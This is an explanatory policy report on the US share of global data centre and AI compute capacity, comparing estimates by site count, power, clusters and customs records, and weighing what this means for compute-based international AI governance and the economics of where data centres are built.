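# Data centre concentration in the United States and its implications for international AI governance

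## What do data centres do for AI, and why would their location matter to regulators?

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers together with their power, cooling and network connections. Banks, hospitals, film-streaming services and government departments run their software in data centres, and so do the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has more data centres than any other country, and its lead is widest in the computers that AI needs. Many writers on AI policy therefore conclude that international rules on AI cannot work unless the United States joins them. Whether they are right depends in part on what these computers do and what a government gains by having them on its territory.

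### Inside an AI data centre

An ordinary data centre holds racks (cabinets) of general-purpose processors and disks. In an AI data centre, the racks hold AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations AI needs. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, but Google and Amazon have their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems.

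Chips working together on one problem exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them tightly and join them with fast fibre-optic networks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's standard rack fits 72 GPUs into a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Air cannot carry away the heat from the Nvidia rack, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips and expel the heat through large chillers outside the building.

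In practice the two kinds of data centre overlap. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) covers the whole industry because any one site may run AI alongside other services. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a database of the largest sites, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that run hardware specialised for AI, have a common owner or operator, and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometres).

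A count of buildings is therefore a poor guide to AI capacity. So is a count of chips, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts instead convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) with the same performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

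Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world total at roughly 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based largely on chip companies' revenues. The largest site in Epoch AI's database in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, and has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its computers draw 1,246 megawatts, enough to power a city the size of San Diego.

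### Training and inference

Training produces a model by running an enormous body of text, images or other data through chips, which adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, takes a very large cluster. Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, took about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculated that a 2024 iPad Pro would have needed several hundred thousand years to do the same job. The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Developers can split a run across several sites, but the extra network links add points of failure. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that single-site training would remain the norm for another two years, though it called this far from certain.

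Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question someone types. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips for this, but a popular service runs many copies at once and needs thousands. They judged that inference already took most of the world's AI compute, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its own workload.

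Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. A rule that covered only final training runs would therefore apply to a small part of what a company like OpenAI does with its chips.

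Data centres don't have to be near the people who use them. Signals travel through cable at around 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply from Texas reaches New York in 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about 50. A frontier model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply, so users hardly notice the travel time, though it can matter for self-driving cars or for video games that AI generates as people play. During training, no user is waiting for a reply. A country can therefore rely heavily on AI while hosting none of the data centres behind it, which leaves its regulators with no facilities to inspect.

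### Why compute attracts regulators

The full case for governing AI through its hardware comes from the same 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, who credit Tim Hwang with an early discussion in 2018. The paper divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Governments have struggled to prevent this; the United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute comes from physical machines, and the paper identifies four properties that make those machines easier to govern.

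Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its site needs permits, a power supply and conspicuous chillers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the organisation's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. Epoch AI compiles the database from news reports, satellite images, permits and company disclosures. A government with its own satellites could presumably find more, but the images would not show what the chips were computing, and a determined state might put some of the chips underground.

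Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one customer's work is not available for another's. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, could in principle require a safety audit for large jobs and cut off customers who break the terms.

Regulators can also measure compute. Chips have measurable specifications, and lawmakers can set a threshold for the total number of operations in a training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Renting that much compute cost at least $100 million at the time, and no publicly known model had used so much. Less than two years later, Grok 4 used about five times that amount, which shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

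The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Because this concentration is in chip production, and lies partly in Taiwan and the Netherlands, a country can have leverage over compute while hosting little of it.

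Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that regulating AI through computing power could become less effective. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, and each dollar buys more operations. Training might spread over many small sites. Some capable models need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Others become risky when people modify them after release. With $200 and one GPU, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download. A country that cannot buy chips also has a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

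One reply to the efficiency problem is that the most capable models at any moment will still need the most compute, so controlling compute would still give regulators influence over those models, even as it gives them less influence over weaker ones. That is plausible as long as more compute keeps producing better models, but the gap between frontier models and those below them can be narrow. Stanford HAI notes that Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several tests.

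The idea has also influenced policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay, attributes the US export controls on AI technology largely to the belief that restricting hardware can control AI development, together with the choice of China as the main target. The first major chip controls date from October 2022, sixteen months before Sastry and colleagues published, so their paper systematised an approach that officials were already acting on.

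### The argument in four steps

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that a state with compute on its own territory will probably find it easier to make AI systems follow its laws than a state with none. The host state can require legal checks when a developer's algorithms and data arrive at the data centre. Laws that a state applies to data centres abroad are harder to enforce, and the host state may contest them.

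This is a claim about an advantage. The common argument about the United States hardens it into a necessity:

1. Most of the world's data centres are in the United States.
2. The state that hosts compute controls it.
3. A rule on AI works only if those who control compute obey it.
4. So multilateral regulation, meaning rules on AI agreed by several states, fails without the United States.

Some reform plans start from similar assumptions. One of them, "Chips for Peace", proposes that the United States and its allies regulate access to AI hardware and share the benefits. A commentary in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, expresses hope that the plan could lead to an international oversight body, but raises the question of what the leading countries would gain from sharing their most advanced AI.

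The US share of the world's capacity depends on what is counted. Carnegie Endowment (2026) places almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters on US soil as of May 2025, and calls the lead fragile. An industry estimate puts the US share of compute capacity in general at 54%. Neither figure isolates the compute used to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A country could host most of the world's AI chips but not the clusters a given rule covers, or host a modest share that includes every frontier training run.

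Hosting a data centre may not give a government control over it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, point out that several governments may claim authority over the same data centre: those of the country where it is located, the country where the operating company has its headquarters, and the country whose residents' data it stores. Whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The company that owns the chips is also often not the one that decides what to run on them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains.

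Whether a regulator needs data centres in its territory to make companies obey depends largely on the kind of rule. Lehdonvirta and colleagues identify two sources of power that do not require hosting compute: authority over the developers themselves, which the United States has, and authority over a market the developers want, which the European Union has. A company with European customers has a reason to follow European product rules wherever its chips are. However, Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI cannot by themselves contain the gravest risks. Thieves can steal a model and run it on a few machines that no regulator will find, and a design for a pathogen needs to leak only once. If they are right, a regulator worried about such dangers has to oversee training, where the location of large clusters matters much more.

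Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because "control" changes meaning between them. The premise about hosting refers to control by a state, while the premise about obedience could refer to control by whoever can switch the machines off, which is usually a company. If US companies comply with a foreign rule for commercial reasons while their government stays outside the agreement, the rule may work without the United States having joined. "Without the United States" is also ambiguous, since it covers both a government that merely declines to sign and one that orders its companies not to comply. And a rule that leaves some American clusters uncovered may still be of some use, even if it protects people less than intended.

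## How much of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States?

The United States hosts about half of the world's data centre capacity and nearly three-quarters of its AI compute. Published estimates of the US share range from 43% to 75%, mostly because estimators count different things, so a figure that is accurate for one purpose can be off by thirty percentage points for another.

Several of the usual sources cover data centres of every kind. Cloudscene, a commercial directory, lists sites, and the International Data Center Authority, an industry body, estimates data centres' power. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a database that adds up capacity building by building. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gave the database's main totals when the firm extended it to China in September 2026. Synergy Research Group, a market research company,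 tracks only the biggest cloud and internet companies.

Other researchers have tried to estimate AI capacity separately. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) picks out the AI-oriented sites in a worldwide inventory of data centres. Epoch AI has made one estimate from a list of known GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) and another, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, from customs records.

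| Source | Date | What the figure counts | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Data Center Authority | — | Power of all data centres (29.2 of 67.7 GW) | 43% |
| Cloudscene | — | Number of sites (5,427 of about 11,700) | 46% |
| Synergy, older release | Before 2025 | Capacity of the biggest cloud and internet companies | 49% |
| Everlyn and colleagues | End of 2026 | Power capacity of all data centres tracked (56 of about 111 GW) | About 50% |
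| Synergy | 2025 | Capacity of the biggest cloud and internet companies | 54% |
| Xie and colleagues | 2024 | Power capacity of AI-oriented sites (9.2 of 13.8 GW) | 67% |
| Epoch AI, customs records | 2022 to 2026 | AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% |
| Epoch AI, cluster list | May 2025 | Performance of known GPU clusters | About 75% |

### Counting sites

Cloudscene lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, while the Pew Research Center, using another directory, Data Center Map, reports just over 3,000. The counts can differ without either being wrong, because compilers must decide how small a server room can be and still count, whether a campus of six buildings is one site or six, and whether to include sites still under construction. Xie and colleagues drew on 14,939 webpages and, after matching duplicate records and merging buildings on the same campus, counted 9,946 facilities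 worldwide.

A US share is meaningful only if the US count and the world total come from the same list. Dividing Data Center Map's US count by Cloudscene's world total, for example, would give a meaningless figure of about 26%.

Even with a perfect list, a count of facilities would give a small facility in an office block the same weight as a gigawatt campus. This matters more as AI sites grow. Under the plans that Xie and colleagues collected, AI-oriented sites would make up 4% of facilities but 29% of power capacity by 2030. Commercial directories also exist largely to help customers find space to rent, so they may miss sites that companies build for their own use, which include many of the largest AI campuses.

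### Measuring power

Power is a better guide to size. The International Data Center Authority estimates that the United States has 29.2 of the world's 67.7 gigawatts, or 43%. Everlyn and colleagues put capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States (about 50%), just over 24 in China (22%), about 15 in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region (14%), about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined (13%), and about 2 in Latin America. The percentages are shares of the sum of these figures, roughly 111 gigawatts.

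The two estimates of the same total are surprisingly far apart, at 68 and 111 gigawatts. Some of the difference may be timing, because the industry is growing quickly. Some may come from the word "power", which can mean either the load a data centre was built to carry or the load it actually draws. Xie and colleagues identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity for 2024, which would have used about 121 terawatt-hours of electricity at full load all year. They estimate that it used 57.2 terawatt-hours, after allowing for partly built projects, halls still being filled with servers, and idle machines. Comparing one country's built capacity with another's actual draw would therefore badly distort their shares.

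Chinese capacity is the largest source of doubt. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of it differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant, the internet company ByteDance, is private and files no annual report with US regulators. Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. SemiAnalysis has an interest in presenting earlier estimates as poor, since it sells a replacement. But it tracks more than 1,000 individual Chinese facilities, and its customers can check the buildings on its list, which they could not do with only a national total.

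Uncertainty about China's capacity is enough to cover the whole range of general estimates of the US share, from 43% to 54%. If China had half the capacity that SemiAnalysis attributes to it, and the other regional figures were right, the US share would be 57%. If China had twice the SemiAnalysis figure, the US share would be 41%.

Power capacity figures also include empty halls. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy in China alongside a shortage of AI capacity, because developers built many of the older sites for small tenants, with designs that don't suit AI. Capacity in those buildings adds to China's total even though it runs no AI.

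### What Synergy's 54% refers to

Hyperscalers are the few companies with very large data centre fleets, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Synergy uses the term for a broader group of 21 cloud and internet firms that also includes Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Its 54% figure is the US share of hyperscale capacity only.

Some papers cite Synergy's figure as the US share of all the world's compute, and the 54% given earlier for compute in general is almost certainly the same number. It is likely to be somewhat high as an estimate of all data centre capacity, because it leaves out the data centres that banks, governments and universities run for themselves, which are probably less concentrated in the United States. The figure is also much too low for AI compute, since a great deal of the capacity it counts is used for other things, such as hosting email, online shops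 and films.

The measured US share depends partly on which companies are counted. According to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), 62% of hyperscale operators have their headquarters in the United States, including the four biggest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 57% of hyperscale capacity, and each has a very large number of data centres in the United States.

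The US share of hyperscale capacity has been rising from the 49% reported in an older Synergy release, and the August 2026 ranking suggests that the rise has continued. Fifteen of the world's 20 largest hyperscale markets (US states or metropolitan areas) are now American, up from 13 two years earlier, while Europe has only one, Dublin. The 15 out of 20 count does not translate into a 75% US share of capacity, because the top 20 markets hold only 60% of hyperscale capacity and the next 20, which hold another 19%, include more foreign locations.

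### Isolating AI

None of the measures so far separates AI chips from other equipment. Xie and colleagues tried to separate them site by site. They began with 451 candidate facilities and found specific public evidence that 181 had AI hardware or a building designed for it. They then trained a statistical model on features such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling, and used it to find other sites that resembled those 181. They counted borderline sites in part. They estimated that AI data centre capacity in 2024 was 13.8 gigawatts worldwide, of which 9.2 were in the United States. Texas had 1.9 gigawatts and Virginia 1.8. Each state's share of the world's AI capacity was larger than many countries' share of ordinary data centres.

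The method has two weaknesses. A campus that runs AI alongside other services can count at its full power, so the figure can include power used for those other services. The researchers also could find little evidence where operators publish little. They rightly treated sites without evidence as unresolved rather than assuming they had no AI, but this does not fill the gap in the data. Chinese capacity is again the most likely to be missing. China and South Korea together account for only 13% of the AI electricity use in the inventory for 2024. The researchers' projection of 2.5 gigawatts of Chinese AI capacity in 2030 also looks low beside the 20 gigawatts of dated projects, for AI and other uses, that Everlyn and colleagues list.

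Epoch AI's cluster list measures computing performance instead of electrical power. Its researchers use public reports to record each cluster's location, owner, chip type and number of chips. Where the number of chips hasn't been published, they often estimate it from the power supply. For a planned Microsoft site in Wisconsin, for example, they inferred 700,000 chips from a stated 1.5 gigawatts, and had to assume which chip model the company would install. Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the total performance was in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leading hosts of scientific supercomputers, had very little.

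A UN panel, among others, has since used the 75% figure, which rests on a small sample. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced the list, estimates that the list covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The researchers, from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, still thought the national shares were broadly representative. That would be true if companies everywhere were equally open about their clusters, but they are not. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

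If the researchers had detected Chinese clusters only half as often as clusters elsewhere, a rough correction would raise China's share from 15% to 26% and lower the US share from 75% to 65%. The United States would still host most of the total, but its share would be two and a half times China's instead of five times.

Lists of the largest sites can also misrepresent national shares. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reported that Epoch AI's database of large AI sites covered about 27% of deployed compute in July 2026, and that three of the top 60 sites were in China. Coverage rose to 44% by September, but much of that increase probably came from researchers adding sites they had missed. A national share calculated from the database in either month would therefore partly reflect where researchers had looked. A ranking by size also leaves out any country that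 spreads its chips over many medium-sized buildings.

### Following the chips through customs

Customs records make it possible to track AI chips even when data centre operators are secretive. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, the method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, joining each processor to its memory late in production. Shipments from there appear in customs records even if the buyer never announces a data centre. For chips that China makes itself, Epoch AI adds data on domestic production.

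On this basis, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The reported US share for the first half of 2026 alone is 78%, so the American lead is still growing.

A country's share depends heavily on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. US export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, and Huawei's chips are weaker.

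Trade data also have faults. Customs categories are broad, and analysts have to infer how much compute a shipment of servers contains. Servers may cross several borders before anyone switches them on, and chips may arrive in a country months before there is a finished building to house them. A running total since 2022 includes chips that have broken or gone out of use. Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of Chinese compute at the end of 2025.

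Still, the customs estimate is a useful check on the cluster list, because the two should have different errors. If secrecy had hidden much of China's compute from the cluster list, the customs records should show a Chinese share well above 15%, but they show a smaller one. This is not conclusive, because the two estimates have different dates and come from the same organisation. Together with the 67% that Xie and colleagues found by a third method, however, it makes a US share of AI compute much below two-thirds unlikely.

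Counting chips in H100-equivalents may understate China's position in inference. The measure is based on arithmetic speed, which matters most in training, whereas inference is often limited by how quickly a chip can read data from memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic and fast memory. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference.

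Counting all of those H20s as full H100s would add about 1.3 million units to a world total of 17.1 million at the end of 2025. If the customs shares still applied then, China's share would rise from 10% to about 16%, and the US share would fall from 72% to 67%. This is an upper limit on the shift, because the newest chips in American data centres also have faster memory than the H100 and should be counted as more than one H100 each on the same basis. The American lead in inference may therefore be a few percentage points smaller than in the usual estimates.

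### How 46% of sites can be 75% of AI compute

An invented example shows how these shares can all be right at once. Suppose the world has two countries and 100 data centres. Country A has 46 of them (40 ordinary sites and six AI campuses), and Country B has the other 54 (50 ordinary sites and four AI campuses). Every ordinary site has a capacity of 40 megawatts and no AI chips. Each AI campus in Country A has a capacity of 200 megawatts and holds 250,000 H100-equivalents. Each one in Country B has a capacity of 150 megawatts and, because its chips are older, holds 125,000 H100-equivalents.

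| | Country A | Country B | Country A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 46 | 54 | 46% |
| Power capacity | 2,800 MW | 2,600 MW | 52% |
| AI campuses | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| AI compute (H100-equivalents) | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 75% |

Country A has fewer data centres than Country B but three times the AI compute. If Country B opened 46 more data centres without AI compute, Country A's share of sites would fall to 32%, but its share of AI compute would not change.

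A directory would list Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Colossus 2, in Memphis, as one data centre each. But Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye inferred it. They bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. A unit's type and size indicate how much heat it can remove, and hence how much power the computers inside can use. They excluded the northernmost of the campus's three zones because its buildings have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. That left four buildings with capacity for 286 megawatts of computers. Blurred, coloured traces in the images showed that the cooling fans were turning, and vapour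 rose from at least one tower, which suggested that computers were running inside.

Three of the four buildings were in operation by August 2026. *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's database, puts their computers at 170 megawatts, after allowing for empty racks (reported occupancy in the area is about 76%). Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales at the time each building opened to estimate that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's performance, so the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

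Colossus 2 has also been growing. Epoch AI's database listed it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late November, and Horinger would have closer to 5% of that capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger's fourth building to open in late December, which would bring the ratio back to about 7%. Even the top of the confidence interval for Horinger's capacity is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

The gap is smaller on cruder measures. Horinger's computers draw about 14% as much power as those at Colossus 2, a higher ratio than for computing because Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing out of each megawatt. The ratio is higher still for the number of chips. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each provide about as much computing as 2.5 H100s, so if Colossus 2 used only these, it would have about 600,000 chips, and Horinger would have nearly a fifth as many. Depending on the measure,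 an analyst could truthfully describe Horinger as equal to Colossus 2, or as a fifth, a seventh or a twentieth of its size.

Comparing two sites cannot establish national shares, because China could in principle make up the difference with many campuses like Horinger. It would need 18 or 19 of them to match Colossus 2, but Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to equal or slightly exceed Horinger. Chip production also suggests that China has not made up the difference. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips in total, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, which is less than half the current capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

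### Which figure to use

The common argument about US control begins by saying that most of the world's data centres are in the United States. By number of sites that is false on Cloudscene's count, and by power it is roughly a coin toss. The premise becomes true when it refers to AI compute, so anyone who wants to defend the argument should word it that way. For other purposes:

- For data centres in general, "about half of the world's capacity" is fair. It follows from the regional totals that Everlyn and colleagues give for the end of 2026, and a careful writer would add that other estimates go as low as 43%.
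- For cloud and internet companies, Synergy's 54% for 2025 is the figure to cite, always with the words "hyperscale capacity".
- For electricity demand and its effects on climate or power grids, the best fit is the estimate by Xie and colleagues that the United States had 67% of AI-oriented capacity in 2024.
- For AI compute, the customs-based 72% since 2022 is the best single number, with about 10% for China. It covers far more of the world than the cluster list. The 75% is acceptable if the writer dates it to May 2025 and says that it refers to known GPU clusters.
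- For the current trend, 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. This describes new chips and should not stand in for the share of everything installed.
- The number of sites is useful for questions about buildings, such as planning permission or local opposition. It should not appear in an argument about who could regulate AI.

For rules on frontier training, none of these shares will do, because none isolates the clusters that frontier developers use.

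## Why is so much built in the United States, and could it move?

The companies that spend most on AI data centres are American, and they build mostly at home. Harvard's Belfer Center put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta in 2024 at over $200 billion, 62% more than the year before. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, projects that the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. It estimates worldwide spending, including by governments, at almost $1 trillion.

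Much of this money comes from the companies' own profits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast by Morgan Stanley that hyperscalers' cash will cover about half of the $2.9 trillion of data centre spending it expects through 2029. Developers who borrow often have to secure the loan in advance, and a long delay can force them to renegotiate it or abandon the project. A hyperscaler that pays out of profits can absorb a delay more easily.

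American companies can build data centres abroad, and cloud companies spent two decades putting theirs near customers all over the world. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news coverage for the reasons behind site choices. They found that AI sites cluster where there is plenty of power, good fibre-optic networks, a cool climate and stable policy. In North America, the attractions include wind and solar power and long-standing tax breaks. Microsoft and Oracle tend to follow regulation and tax incentives, while Google and Meta look for renewable power and good connections. The method captures the reasons companies are willing to publish, which may not be the ones that decided where they built.

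Speed is probably among the most important reasons so much is built in the United States. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 chips by December. Also in June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for large AI sites, which it calls gigafactories. A year later, nobody had begun to build one.

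### The Carnegie cost model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre to estimate the value of speed. They modelled it in ten countries, not including China: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

The costs in the model include chips and servers, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and tax. For income, the researchers assume the operator rents out Nvidia GB200 chips at an initial $10 an hour, customers use 70% of the available hours, and rents fall as newer chips appear. The operator replaces the chips every four years. The model adds up twelve years of cash flow and the site's estimated value at the end, discounting future money at about 6% a year after inflation. The resulting life-cycle value of the site is roughly $10 billion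 in the United States.

Countries also differ in "time to power", the number of months between a project's approval and its first working chips. The researchers estimate it at 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Each estimate is the average of two cases, one in which the operator waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs gas turbines or engines on site until the connection arrives (known as behind-the-meter power).

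| Change at a 100-megawatt US site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

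A one-year delay reduces the site's value by about 5.5%, more than any other similarly plausible change the researchers tested. Electricity costs equal less than 5% of a US site's annual revenue in the model, so they matter less than people often suppose. Land and labour matter even less. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, and their prices are much the same everywhere.

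The delay figure depends heavily on the discount rate. A site like this earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and a late start mostly postpones that income. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $566 million less today, which is close to the model's $543 million. Delay would be more costly to an investor who demanded a higher return. The calculation also seems to leave out the benefit of getting a better model to customers before a rival does, which matters a great deal to frontier developers, so $543 million is probably an underestimate for them.

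The consultancy CRA (2025) calculated that a hyperscaler would pay almost 25% more for energy to start a year sooner, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it should be willing to pay at least double. CRA assumed a capital cost of about $12 million per megawatt, far below the cost of a site full of AI chips, which may explain much of the gap. Both calculations support the view that developers will accept expensive power if it comes early.

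### How delays reorder the countries

In the baseline, the UAE ranks first, with a life-cycle value 3.5% above that of the United States, and Germany ranks last. Small changes in timing reorder the top half of the ranking.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline | UAE first, United States second, India fifth |
| United States nine months faster | United States first |
| United States one year slower | United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
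| India one year faster | India second |
| UAE 18 months slower | UAE fourth |

The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence in their US timeline and less in those for other countries. They started the US estimate from Epoch AI's list of large sites, where projects took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because connection queues are getting longer and the list may over-represent unusually fast projects. The UAE figure rests largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. A two-month difference between the UAE and the United States is therefore well within the margin of error, but the year-and-a-half gap between the United States and Germany is not.

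The ranking also does not explain why the United States hosts nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. If a one-year delay costs a US site 5.5% and drops it behind Finland, Canada and India, then all three must already be within about 5.5% of the United States, and differences that small cannot account for such a large share. The home base and wealth of the hyperscalers must be part of the explanation, and so must the size of the country's power system. The model values a single 100-megawatt site, so it does not capture how many such sites a country could supply. The United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against 1,900 in India and just over 800 in all the Gulf monarchies together.

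Having fifty states also helps, because a developer that meets resistance in one can try another. The US timeline in the model describes places like Texas, not California. In January 2025, Texas took eleven days to approve a permit for ten gas turbines at Abilene. In Indiana, a large site that Amazon built for Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months, because the construction and air-quality permits were processed at the same time.

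### Power shortages and local opposition

The American advantage in speed depends on access to power, which is becoming harder to get. A new power source took an average of five years to connect to the US grid in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five. A new data centre in Northern Virginia, the traditional centre of the industry, can wait up to seven years to be connected. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company's biggest problem is a lack of power, not a glut of chips.

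The strain varies considerably between regions. Chen and colleagues divided the electricity that each region's data centres are likely to need in 2030 by the region's projected generating capacity. They treat a ratio above 0.25 as a sign that a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times. Oregon is above that level, Virginia is close to it, and Ireland approaches 0.5. Texas stays below 0.10 because its power system is large and varied. Texas also lets new power plants connect before all transmission upgrades are finished, provided they cut their output when the lines are full. Connection takes two to three years there, compared with typically five to seven elsewhere in the country.

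Many developers avoid the queue by generating power on site, which can let a data centre open a year or more sooner. Colossus, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, relied on about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. Xie and colleagues project that on-site generation will supply 20% of the electricity for US AI data centres by 2030, nearly all of it from fossil fuels. In Texas, it accounts for just over half of the AI capacity that developers plan to add.

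On-site gas usually costs more than grid power and pollutes the air nearby, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold its output through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard on-site gas as a temporary measure until a grid connection is available, and say that without it American timelines would look more like Germany's. They also cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could fit in some 110 gigawatts of new data centres if data centres cut their demand on the grid just 1% of the time.

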